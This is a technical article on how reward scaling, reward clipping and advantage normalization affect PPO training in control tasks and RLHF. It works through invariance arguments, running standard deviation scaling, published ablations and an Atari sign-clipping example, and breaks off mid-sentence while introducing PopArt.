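# Reward scaling, reward clipping and advantage normalization, from PPO for control to RLHF

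## Rewards, advantages and which rescalings leave the goal unchanged

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Policy-gradient methods do this by directly raising the probabilities of actions that turned out well and lowering those of actions that turned out badly. Textbook versions use the rewards as the designer wrote them, but working code usually divides them by running statistics, clips them to a range, subtracts means or standardizes whole batches before the update. These practices developed in work on Atari games and simulated robots, and engineers later carried many of them into the training of language models. Some of these steps only change the units, while others change which behaviour training favours, even though the code for both looks much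 alike.

### From a reward to an update

The *policy* $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent, usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, takes action $a$ in state $s$. Step $t$ yields a reward $r_t$. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A second network, the *value model* or critic $V(s)$, predicts the return from a state. The *advantage* estimates how much better an action did than the value model predicted. Over one step that is $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$: the reward that came in, plus the predicted remainder, minus the earlier prediction. Most code blends in the following steps with shrinking weights, $\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\delta_{t+1} +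 (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$, an estimator that goes by the name of generalized advantage estimation.

The policy gradient is then an average over a batch of $N$ steps:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Each action's log-probability changes in proportion to its advantage, so the size of the advantage matters as well as its sign. This is why the units of the reward matter in practice.

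Collecting data is expensive, and it is tempting to take many gradient steps on one batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reported that doing so with the plain formula often produces destructively large updates. Their remedy, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), tracks the ratio of new to old action probabilities, $\rho_t = \pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)\,/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the batch and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is $\pi_\theta$ as the updates change it, and maximizes

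$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops increasing once an update has made a good action 20 percent more likely. Taking the minimum keeps the penalty when the ratio has moved in the wrong direction. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores shifted and scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 with no limit on the update. This clipping applies to the probability ratio and leaves rewards unchanged, so it is different from reward clipping. Work on language models still starts from the same formula. For example, the background section of *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives it unchanged, alongside a learned value function.

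Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies these methods to text. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the pipeline into three steps: train a language model that can follow user questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The *reward model* learns from pairs of answers to one prompt, under the assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) that people prefer answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. It outputs one score for the whole response, which PPO code assigns to the last token. Because the score is only a proxy for what people want, every token also receives a *KL penalty*,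 $-\beta\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$, with coefficient $\beta$, which discourages drift from a fixed reference model, usually the model from which this stage began. Schulman and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, but theirs measured distance from the previous update's policy, which changes during training.

### Where code rescales a number

A number can change size at three points on its way into the update:

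1. The environment's reward, or in RLHF the reward model's score, as it arrives.
2. The token-level reward stream, after the KL penalties have joined the score. Control tasks produce a reward at every step from the start, so for them this point coincides with the previous one.
3. The advantages, after the value model has done its part and just before the policy loss.

The PPO code in OpenAI's Baselines library, which many later libraries copied, rescales both rewards and advantages. According to *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, from the ICLR Blog Track, the Atari version replaces each reward with its sign. The version for simulated robots divides rewards by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum of rewards, then clips the result to a range, usually −10 to 10. Both versions normalize the advantages in each minibatch by subtracting their mean and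 dividing by their standard deviation. The algorithm listing in the original PPO paper has no normalization step between computing advantages and optimizing.

Any transformation at point 1 or 2 changes what the value model learns to predict, whereas standardizing advantages at point 3 affects only the policy's loss.

### Five rules

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$. A rescaling leaves the goal unchanged, in the strict sense, if it preserves the order of every pair of policies under $J$. Otherwise, the *optimization target*, the quantity that training is actually maximizing, no longer matches the reward that the designer wrote down.

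(a) Multiplying every reward by one positive constant $c$ keeps the ranking of policies, because it multiplies every return, and so every $J(\pi)$, by $c$. This holds whatever the environment's dynamics, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes in passing. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that only two other kinds of change keep the order of all policies in a given environment. One is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, with $\Phi$ any function of the state. The other redistributes reward among the possible next states of an action without changing the action's average reward.

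The constant has to multiply every term in the objective, but in practice one is often left unscaled. Schulman and colleagues allow for an entropy bonus, which encourages a random policy and has its own fixed coefficient. If rewards double and that coefficient stays the same, the bonus counts for half as much relative to the rewards, and the optimum can move. The Baselines defaults set the coefficient to 0.01 for Atari and 0 for simulated robots, so of these two, only Atari is affected. The KL coefficient $\beta$ in RLHF raises the same problem, with larger consequences. A running standard deviation is also not strictly one constant, since it drifts during training.

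(b) Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless when all episodes have the same length. Otherwise it pays for long episodes, or for short ones if the constant is negative. Take two policies and ignore discounting:

| Policy | Steps | Total reward | After +0.1 per step | After −0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Slow | 20 | 3 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

With the reward as designed, the quick policy is better by 1. A bonus of 0.1 per step puts the slow policy ahead, because its 15 extra steps add 1.5 to its return. If both policies always ran for 20 steps, each would gain 2 and the gap would stay at 1.

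Adding a constant $b$ to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged in a discounted task that never ends, but can change them when episodes end. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies, and with discounting the added constant is a special case, with $\Phi = -b/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. The proof in *Calculus on MDPs* uses the shaped return of a $T$-step episode, $G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The last term depends only on the starting state, and the middle term vanishes if the episode never ends. If the episode ends, the constant potential adds $b(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$ to the return, which grows with $T$ when $b$ is positive. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ as the term that can alter the optimal policy. The usual fix, given in *A Unified Framework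 for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to require zero potential at terminal states, which a non-zero constant potential cannot satisfy.

Language model responses vary in length, so adding a constant to every token's reward favors longer responses if the constant is positive and shorter ones if it is negative. Without discounting, adding a constant to the single score at the end shifts every response's return by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking.

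Pairwise comparisons determine reward-model scores only up to a shift, which can differ from prompt to prompt. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on $R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)$, so adding any $\delta(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$ leaves it unchanged. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call reward functions that differ only by such a shift equivalent, and conclude that scores should not be compared across prompts.

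The shift also leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all answers sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and any term that depends only on the prompt drops out. In practice, the shift can still affect PPO, because the advantage is the score minus the value model's prediction, and the value model has to learn $\delta(x)$ during training. Wu and colleagues proved that PPO, starting from the same value model, can make different updates under two equivalent reward functions. Their alternative, which uses only the difference in reward between two answers to a prompt, beat PPO in 57.0 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-4, but it differs from PPO in several other ways, so this result cannot be attributed to the shift.

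The scale of the scores can be recovered from people's comparisons because their judgments are noisy. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 1 between two scores means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88 percent. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains that noiseless comparisons would make only the order of the scores recoverable.

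The free shift can still be meaningful in a trained model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled responses to many prompts and kept the 30 percent with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the mean score of separate reference answers to the same prompt, which leaves every ranking within a prompt intact. On the HelpSteer dataset, where people rate helpfulness from 0 to 4, the subtraction lowered the average rating of the kept responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six main reward models. Random selection gives 2.83 and the raw scores gave 3.20 to 3.33, so the subtraction removed a good part of the gain over random selection. The shifts evidently reflected which prompts drew better answers, although the loss did not require this of the reward models trained on pairs. This evidence concerns choosing training data. It is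 no argument against subtracting a prompt's mean in a policy gradient, where the shift averages out anyway.

(d) Clipping rewards can change how policies rank. Suppose one policy earns a single reward of 10 and another earns three rewards of 1. The first has the higher total, 10 to 3, but if each reward is replaced by its sign, the second leads 3 to 1. Mnih and colleagues, who clipped Atari rewards this way in a 2015 paper, warned in a passage quoted in the ICLR Blog Track post that their agent "cannot differentiate between rewards of different magnitude." The effect depends on how often clipping changes a reward. Sign clipping has no effect in a game whose only rewards are +1 and −1, and a bound of 10 has almost none when rewards rarely exceed 3.

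(e) Dividing rewards by a number that differs between states or prompts changes how much each one counts relative to the others. Within an episode, this can change which action looks best. Suppose one door leads to a reward of 2 and another to a reward of 1, and the code divides the first reward by 4 and the second by 1. The rewards become 0.5 and 1, so the agent chooses the second door, even though its original reward is smaller.

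Prompts are a milder case, since the policy does not choose which prompt it gets. Dividing all the scores for one prompt by the same positive number does not change which answer to that prompt is best. But one network has to answer every prompt, and improving its answers to some prompts can make others worse. Suppose policy P averages 3 on a first prompt and 0 on a second, while Q averages 0 and 1. Over both prompts P leads, 1.5 to 0.5. If the scores vary widely on the first prompt and little on the second, the code might divide them by 6 and 0.5 respectively, and then Q leads, 1 to 0.25. Subtracting a different number for each prompt would not change the gap between the policies, because both would lose the same amount.

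### The best policy and the road to it

Changing the rewards can leave the optimal policy the same and still affect how fast training reaches it, or whether it does. Potential-based shaping, for example, is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, but *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the choice of potential affects how fast training converges and therefore how much data it needs. Multiplying rewards by a positive constant also preserves the optimal policy in theory. In practice, according to the ICLR Blog Track post, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2020 that reward scaling can significantly affect PPO's performance, and they recommended using it.

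By contrast, reward clipping discards information about the size of rewards. Mnih and colleagues knew this, but accepted it because clipping bounded the error derivatives and let them use the same learning rate across games with very different scores. Which policy an operation ranks highest is therefore a separate question from how quickly and steadily training moves towards that policy, and the answer to one is weak evidence about the other. If a game score rises after someone adds reward clipping, the gradients may have behaved better, or the sign of a reward may have been a good enough substitute for its size in that game.

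## Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant doesn't change the goal, so a programmer can divide rewards that are too large by some number, but choosing that number is difficult. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that rewards in HumanoidStandup, a standard robot task, can reach the millions. OpenAI's Baselines code picks the divisor from the data during training. This method spread widely because, according to the ICLR Blog Track post, the libraries Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL built their PPO to match the last version of that code, from January 2020.

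### Three steps by hand

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, wrote the scheme out as a short algorithm. It starts with $R_0 = 0$ and an empty set of running statistics, and does three things with each reward $r_t$:

1. Compute a running sum, $R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t$.
2. Add $R_t$ to the running mean and standard deviation.
3. Give the learner $r_t / \sigma_t$, where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of all the sums so far.

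The learner trains on scaled rewards instead of $r_t$, so the value model learns to predict their sums. Baselines also clips each scaled reward to between −10 and 10 before training.

Take rewards of 1, 2 and 3 with $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Step | Reward | Running sum $R_t$ | Standard deviation so far | Scaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 71 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 × 1 + 2 = 2.9 | 0.95 | 2.1 |
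| 3 | 3 | 0.9 × 2.9 + 3 = 5.61 | 1.89 | 1.6 |

The first row looks odd because a single reward has no spread, so its standard deviation is zero and can't be used as a divisor. The usual code avoids this by starting its running statistics with a count of 0.0001, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The standard deviation after the first reward is then tiny but not zero, which gives a scaled reward of 71 that is clipped to 10. The documentation of lagom, a smaller reinforcement-learning library, describes the same problem, and lagom leaves the first reward unscaled.

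The reward of 3 also comes out smaller than the reward of 2, because the divisor doubled between them. This distortion has mostly faded after a few thousand steps, when one more sum hardly changes the standard deviation and neighbouring rewards get almost the same divisor.

### Why a sum, and why a backward one

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards themselves would not account for the size of the returns, which the value model has to predict. Two tasks with equally large rewards can have very different returns. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 on each of 100 steps gives a return of about 63 at the first step, while a single reward of 1 somewhere in the episode gives at most 1. *Return-based Scaling* (2021), which proposes a different normalization, also contrasts dense and sparse rewards and concludes that the scale of the rewards is not enough to set the divisor.

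The natural statistic would then be the standard deviation of the returns. The code cannot compute it when a reward arrives, because a return is a sum over future rewards. It instead uses the standard deviation of the running sum $R_t$, which adds up the rewards already received and discounts the oldest most. This relies on the rewards having similar statistics forwards and backwards in time. For a process that runs indefinitely with stable statistics, the two standard deviations are exactly equal, because the variance of a discounted sum then depends only on the covariance between rewards a given number of steps apart, which is the same in both directions.

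The assumption fails for short episodes. In the example above, the true returns are 5.23, 4.7 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.95, half that of the backward sums. It also fails when the only reward comes at the end of an episode. Suppose every episode lasts 100 steps and gives a reward of 1 on the last step, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and the backward sum reset for each episode. The backward sum is 0 for 99 steps and 1 for one step, so its standard deviation is 0.10 and the final reward is scaled to about 10. The returns have a standard deviation of 0.18, and dividing by that would scale the reward to about 5.5.

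The scheme does not keep returns near 1 either, since a standard deviation measures spread and does not depend on the average level. If a task pays 1 per step and never ends, the sum climbs to 100 and stays there. After a million steps, the standard deviation of all the sums so far is about 0.7, so the scaled reward is about 1.4 and the return about 140, up from 100 before scaling. An older documentation page for Gymnasium, the standard library of environments for reinforcement learning, says that an exponential moving average of the scaled rewards has variance $(1-\gamma)^2$. That average is $(1-\gamma)$ times the running sum, so the guarantee is that the running sum has variance 1, with no constraint on its mean.

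### Why the mean stays in

The same code normalizes observations by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. It only divides rewards, because adding a constant to every step's reward favors longer episodes if the constant is positive and shorter ones if it is negative.

Suppose a walking robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, in episodes that end when it falls. Subtracting the mean reward turns every reward into 0, so staying upright earns no more than falling. The code actually stores the mean of the running sums, which approaches 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and episodes are long. Subtracting that mean would be worse, because every step would then have a reward of about −99 before division, and falling immediately would be the best policy. The current Gymnasium wrapper leaves the mean in, and a comment in its source points to a discussion among Baselines users. The lagom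 documentation warns more generally that subtracting the mean changes the shape of the reward and might hurt performance.

Subtracting a mean from the rewards could also interfere with learning. *Return-based Scaling* points out that with an offset in the reward, the value model must estimate how much of the episode is left, and a large offset can make this the main thing it has to learn.

### What happens when an episode ends

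The algorithm printed by Engstrom and colleagues never resets the running sum, so rewards from one episode carry over into the next. Stable-Baselines3 adds the final reward to the sum, updates the statistics, and then resets the sum to zero for each finished environment, whether the episode terminated or reached its time limit. When an episode terminates, Gymnasium's single-environment wrapper drops the old sum before adding the final reward, so the next episode's sum starts from that reward. When an episode reaches its time limit, the wrapper carries the whole sum over.

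Suppose the episode with rewards 1, 2 and 3 ends there, and the next one opens with a reward of 1:

| Rule | Sum after the final reward | Sum after the next episode's first reward |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm in Engstrom and colleagues | 5.61 | 6.05 |
| Stable-Baselines3 | 5.61 | 1 |
| Gymnasium, true ending | 3 | 3.7 |
| Gymnasium, time limit | 5.61 | 6.05 |

The scaled final reward is therefore 1.6 in Stable-Baselines3 and 3.3 under Gymnasium's rule for a true ending, where the sums 1, 2.9 and 3 have a standard deviation of only 0.92. These differences matter most when episodes are short or the final reward is large. In episodes of a thousand steps with steady rewards, a few unusual sums at the boundary change little.

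Gymnasium also has a version for environments running in parallel. According to the documentation, it restarts an environment's sum when that environment resets, unlike the single-environment wrapper, so moving a script from one to the other can change the rewards slightly. Also according to the documentation, Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, computed the discounted sum incorrectly from version 0.25, and version 0.27 fixed the error. According to a comment in the current source, using the discounted sum in place of the reward "makes no sense" and stays only for backward compatibility.

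In a Stable-Baselines3 request reproduced in Good First Issue's *Assert that the VecNormalize wrapper handles the new truncations correctly* (2022), a maintainer guessed that the treatment of time limits should not matter much, because the scaling is meant to avoid large values and "to evolve with the agent performance." The site still lists the request as open.

### The same event, a different reward

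Evolving with performance is as much a side effect of this scaling as its purpose. As the policy improves, it collects more reward, its running sums spread out, and the divisor grows, so the same event earns a smaller scaled reward late in training than early on.

Suppose the sums average 10 with a standard deviation of 5 during the first million steps, so a reward of 3 is scaled to 0.6. The policy then improves, and over the second million steps the sums average 60 with a standard deviation of 20. The usual statistics weight every sum since the start of training equally, so the divisor after two million steps is the standard deviation of both groups together, about 29, which scales the same reward to 0.10. Dividing by the standard deviation of the sums from the second million steps alone would give 0.15. The pooled standard deviation is larger because it also includes the gap between the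 two averages.

*Return-based Scaling* reported large shifts in the statistics relevant to scaling on 57 Atari games between the first 10 million frames of training and the frames after 800 million. An example in Gymnasium's documentation shows drift on a much shorter timescale. It runs three copies of a simple car-on-a-hill task for 100 random steps, with and without the wrapper. Scaling multiplies the average reward by 4.8 and the standard deviation of the rewards by 9.6. A constant divisor would have multiplied both by the same factor, so the divisor must have changed during those 100 steps. The rewards grew because the wrapper enlarges small rewards as well as shrinking large ones.

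Drift in the divisor barely changes the goal within one batch of PPO data, since the divisor moves very little over a couple of thousand steps late in training, and PPO discards the data after each update. Over the whole run, the drift mostly affects the value model, whose earlier predictions are on the old scale and are therefore too high when the divisor grows. A fixed entropy bonus also gains weight as the rewards shrink, but the Baselines settings for robot tasks don't use one.

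PopArt, an alternative that Henderson and colleagues mentioned as a first attempt at a more principled method, addresses the problem in the value model directly, by normalizing the model's targets. Whenever the normalization statistics change, PopArt adjusts the last layer so that the unnormalized predictions stay the same. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested it on a toy chain of states with 20 copies of an actor-critic agent, each trained for 5,000 steps. The agent did better with PopArt across several orders of magnitude of reward scale. The paper acknowledges that tuning the learning rate for each scale would have solved this small problem, but that such tuning is not enough in larger ones.

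The drift has some practical consequences:

- Anyone who reloads a trained agent needs the old statistics too. Gymnasium warns that the scaling will be wrong if the wrapper is new or the policy has changed recently. Stable-Baselines3 saves the statistics with the wrapper, though not the partly accumulated sums.
- Both libraries can freeze the statistics during evaluation. Stable-Baselines3 also keeps the latest unscaled reward available, and progress should be judged on unscaled rewards, since a curve of scaled rewards can stay flat while the policy improves.
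- The wrapper has its own $\gamma$, and it should match the learner's. A user asked about this on the Stable-Baselines tracker, and the answer, reposted in Lightrun's *Some questions regarding VecNormalize*, was yes. With a mismatch, the code measures the spread of a different sum from the one the value model has to predict.
- Gymnasium's wrapper does not clip after scaling, while Stable-Baselines3 clips at 10 by default.

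### What the ablations measured

Engstrom and colleagues listed nine features of the Baselines PPO code that the PPO paper barely mentions or leaves out. They had enough compute to fully test four: reward scaling, clipping of the value model's updates, a special initialization of the network weights, and a learning rate that declines during training. They trained agents with all 16 on-off combinations on Humanoid and Walker2d, two walking tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. For each combination, they tried a grid of learning rates with five random seeds and kept the rate with the best average. This left 80 agents per task. For each feature, they plotted histograms of the agents' final rewards with it on and with it off.

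They concluded that reward scaling, the declining learning rate and the initialization each had a significant effect, and that the highest rewards in their grid required all three. Testing every combination guards against crediting a feature that only looks useful alongside another particular feature, and retuning the learning rate makes the comparison fairer to the unscaled agents. The main weakness of the design is that comparing a histogram of all agents with scaling to one of all agents without it averages over the other three features, which hides interactions.

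With value clipping as Baselines implements it, the value loss stops decreasing once a prediction moves more than $\epsilon$ from its previous value. This $\epsilon$ is in units of reward, but it has the same numerical value as the policy's clipping range, typically 0.2. In a task with a reward of 5 per step, discounted returns approach 500 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A value model that starts near zero and moves by roughly 0.2 per batch would reach only about 100 after 500 batches. Scaling the rewards makes the distance far shorter. Part of the apparent benefit of scaling may therefore be protection from value clipping, and the histograms cannot separate the two effects.

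Five seeds is also a small number in this field. Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and got average learning curves that differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Engstrom and colleagues' comparisons are less vulnerable to this problem because they pool 40 agents on each side and the results agree across two tasks.

The same paper contains a table that readers can easily take for a measurement of reward scaling. It compares full PPO with PPO-Minimal, a stripped version, using at least 80 agents per entry:

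| Task | PPO | PPO-Minimal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3292 | 2735 | +20% |
| Hopper | 2513 | 2142 | +17% |
| Humanoid | 806 | 674 | +20% |

PPO-Minimal drops all the code-level features, including reward scaling, reward clipping, the initialization and the learning-rate schedule. The 17 to 20 percent is their joint effect, and the table does not isolate the effect of scaling.

In a further variant, the researchers removed PPO's ratio clipping and used a grid search to find the best combination of the other features. The best settings on all three tasks scaled the rewards. On Humanoid, the scaling used the return-based statistic, but on Walker2d and Hopper it used a setting labelled "rewards", which presumably uses the spread of individual rewards. This is a small hint that the discounted sum may matter less than having some divisor.

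### Does it have to be a running statistic?

In an appendix to *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) tested reward scaling on its own on eight MuJoCo tasks, with ten runs per task and a million steps per run. Scaling more than doubled the average reward on Humanoid, Walker and Hopper. Dividing by a constant instead of the running standard deviation gave the same performance.

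The second result is more informative because it separates the effect of rescaling from the effect of changing the divisor during training. If a constant divisor works as well, the benefit on these tasks comes from putting the rewards in a good range, and adapting the divisor only saves having to choose one.

Doubling the reward is a much larger effect than the 17 to 20 percent that Engstrom and colleagues found for the whole bundle. Tuning may explain much of the gap. Hsu and colleagues fixed the value model's learning rate at 0.00002 and list no search over it. Engstrom and colleagues tuned that rate separately for each algorithm and chose rates 5 to 20 times higher for PPO and PPO-Minimal. PPO-Minimal, which doesn't scale rewards, had a value learning rate four times that of full PPO on Humanoid, but a lower one on Walker2d. Unscaled rewards should hurt most when the value model learns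 slowly and has to predict large returns. This is an inference across two papers with different code, and neither tested it.

Hsu and colleagues' own explanation also concerns the value model. A freshly initialized value model outputs small numbers, say between −0.5 and 0.5. If the rewards are around 5, they are much larger than the predictions, so the advantage is close to the raw reward. Dividing the rewards makes them similar in size to the predictions.

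They expected the advantages to have "bumpy" distributions dominated by the reward values without scaling, and smoother distributions with it. To check, they plotted histograms of the normalized advantages from the first 100 steps of training. Scaling did centre and smooth the histograms, with the largest effect on Humanoid, Walker and Hopper, the three tasks where it improved performance most.

That match is suggestive, but it is a correlation over eight tasks and falls well short of a test. The histograms cover only the very start of training, while the gain in reward appears over a million steps, and a smoother histogram could be a by-product of scaling that does nothing for learning. A direct experiment would leave the rewards unscaled and start the value model at the right scale, to see whether the benefit disappears. Hsu and colleagues leave this to future work.

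Another reason to look at the value model is that Baselines standardizes the advantages before the policy update. If the rewards and the value predictions both shrink by the same factor, so do the advantages, and standardizing them removes the factor. With no entropy bonus, the reward scale can then affect the policy only through how well and how fast the value model learns, or through Baselines' cap on the size of the two networks' combined gradient. This narrows the possible explanations but doesn't confirm the one about initialization.

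### Results beyond these two studies

Before either PPO study, Henderson and colleagues tested constant reward factors in DDPG, an algorithm that learns an action-value function from stored past experience. Published work often multiplied rewards by 0.1. Henderson and colleagues ran five seeds per setting and found that the factor could have a large effect, but not a consistent one across tasks and factors. On HalfCheetah, the agent failed to learn with factors below 0.01. Adding layer normalization, which rescales the activations inside the network, changed the factor's effect, and they took this as a sign that the sensitivity comes from training deep networks with gradients.

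A month earlier, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had reported that rescaling did not improve DDPG at all on Half-Cheetah and Hopper, despite published claims that the algorithm was highly sensitive to it. The disagreement fits Henderson and colleagues' own finding of inconsistent results. Both results come from DDPG, so they are indirect evidence for PPO.

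Later work on PPO-like methods suggests that the benefit depends on the task. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) switched observation and reward normalization on and off, and found little effect on Ant, a large effect on Humanoid, and no task where either hurt performance. It therefore recommends using both.

*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) tested replacements, borrowed from the DreamerV3 agent, that are meant to handle rewards of any size. One of them, symlog, has the value model predict a logarithmically compressed return. On robot-control tasks, and on Atari with clipped rewards, every replacement did about as well as the PPO baseline or slightly worse. On Atari with unclipped rewards, symlog greatly improved performance. The paper suggests that these tricks help by normalizing returns, and add little once returns are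 in a reasonable range. Dividing by a running standard deviation may well have the same limit, and it did not help when researchers tried it in RLHF.

Reward scaling is still standard in new agents. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses it alongside bounds on the return. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports a more cautionary result. Its agent, a DDQN, learns action values and adjusts a setting of an evolutionary search algorithm while the search tries to turn a string of $n$ bits into all ones. The researchers divided the agent's reward by the fixed number $n$. At $n = 50$, the original reward already worked well. At $n = 100$, scaling raised a measure of how often training produced good policies from 0.05 to 0.29, but performance later diverged, and the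 best policies came from the early phase of learning. The divisor was constant, so a drifting scale cannot have caused the divergence, and a well-chosen scale evidently did not make the later training stable.

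## Clipping rewards

Unlike dividing all the rewards in a batch by nearly the same number, clipping changes their relative sizes. The practice predates PPO and comes from DQN (deep Q-network), an agent that learns to predict the return from each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained DQN on seven games with the same network, algorithm and settings. Because the games' scores differ widely in scale, the paper set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, and left zeros unchanged. Mnih and colleagues kept the rule in 2015, and OpenAI's Baselines PPO adopted it for Atari.

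### What clipping does for the gradients

Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards to keep the error derivatives small enough for one learning rate to work across games. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, worked out how the scale of the targets affects the updates. In a value network trained by plain gradient descent on squared error, the update to the lower layers is proportional to the prediction error times the weights of the last layer, and both grow in proportion to the targets. The updates to the lower layers therefore grow with the square of the targets, so a game with scores 100 times larger gets updates 10,000 times larger.

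They also measured gradient norms while training Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on 57 Atari games. Without clipping rewards or errors, the typical norm varied by more than six orders of magnitude across 95 percent of the games. With clipping, it still varied by almost four, presumably because games that give a reward every few steps have much larger returns than games that rarely give one.

### Sign, clip and frame skipping

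The word "clipping" refers to two operations. True clipping limits a reward to the range from −1 to 1, so a reward of 0.3 stays 0.3. The sign rule replaces a reward with its sign, so 0.3 becomes 1. Baselines uses the sign rule for Atari, while many papers describe the same step as clipping to [−1, 1]. Both operations give the same result when rewards are whole numbers, as Atari scores are. On a control task with a reward between 0 and 1 per step for good posture, true clipping changes nothing, while the sign rule gives a robot that barely stands the same reward as one that stands perfectly.

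According to the ICLR Blog Track post, the Baselines code repeats each action for four frames, adds up the rewards from those frames, and then takes the sign of the sum. Two 10-point rewards within the same four frames add up to 20, which is clipped to 1, while a gain and an equal loss cancel to 0. The clipped return is therefore the number of steps with a positive total reward minus the number with a negative one.

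*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper on learning rewards from people's comparisons, also used the standard Atari set-up, including clipping rewards to ±1. The scale of the learned reward was arbitrary, so the researchers set its standard deviation to 0.05, which let them keep the training settings they used with the real reward. At that scale, clipping to ±1 would affect only rewards more than 20 standard deviations from zero.

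### Sixty dots or four ghosts

Ms. Pac-Man is an example of how the sign rule changes the goal. According to the scoring tables in Atari Online's *Ms. Pac-Man* and Arcade History's *Ms. Pac-Man [Model CX2675]*, a dot is worth 10 points, an energy pill 50, and the four ghosts she can eat after a pill 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. This example assumes that each event falls on its own step and that there is no discounting.

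| Plan | Points | Clipped return |
|---|---|---|
| 60 dots | 600 | 60 |
| 29 dots, one energy pill, four ghosts | 290 + 50 + 3,000 = 3,340 | 29 + 1 + 4 = 34 |

The ghost plan scores more than five times as many points, but an agent trained on clipped rewards should prefer the dots, 60 to 34. The fourth ghost is worth 160 dots on the scoreboard and one dot in training. The clipped agent still gains from a ghost that happens to be in its path, but chasing one is a mistake if the detour costs it two dots. (Van Hasselt and colleagues give 25 points for a pellet, which would change the totals but not the ranking.)

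*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot et al., 2018) describes a hypothetical version of Bowling with a single throw, where the reward is the number of pins knocked down. After clipping, every policy that knocks down at least one pin is optimal.

Researchers evaluate agents trained with clipped rewards on the real game score. The 2013 paper already did this, changing the rewards only during training and testing on the unmodified games. Clipping is one of several differences between the training objective and the published score, since training also discounts rewards and, in the Baselines code, ends the episode whenever the agent loses a life. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe clipping as optimizing the frequency of rewards instead of their sum, and they count it as domain knowledge that happens to work on Atari. A good score from an agent trained this way therefore depends partly on the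 game. In most Atari games, collecting many rewards of any size is a decent way to score many points.

### PopArt: rescaling what the network has to fit

PopArt, the method van Hasselt and colleagues proposed instead, leaves the rewards alone and normalizes the value network's targets. For each target $Y$, which is the raw reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state, it does the following:

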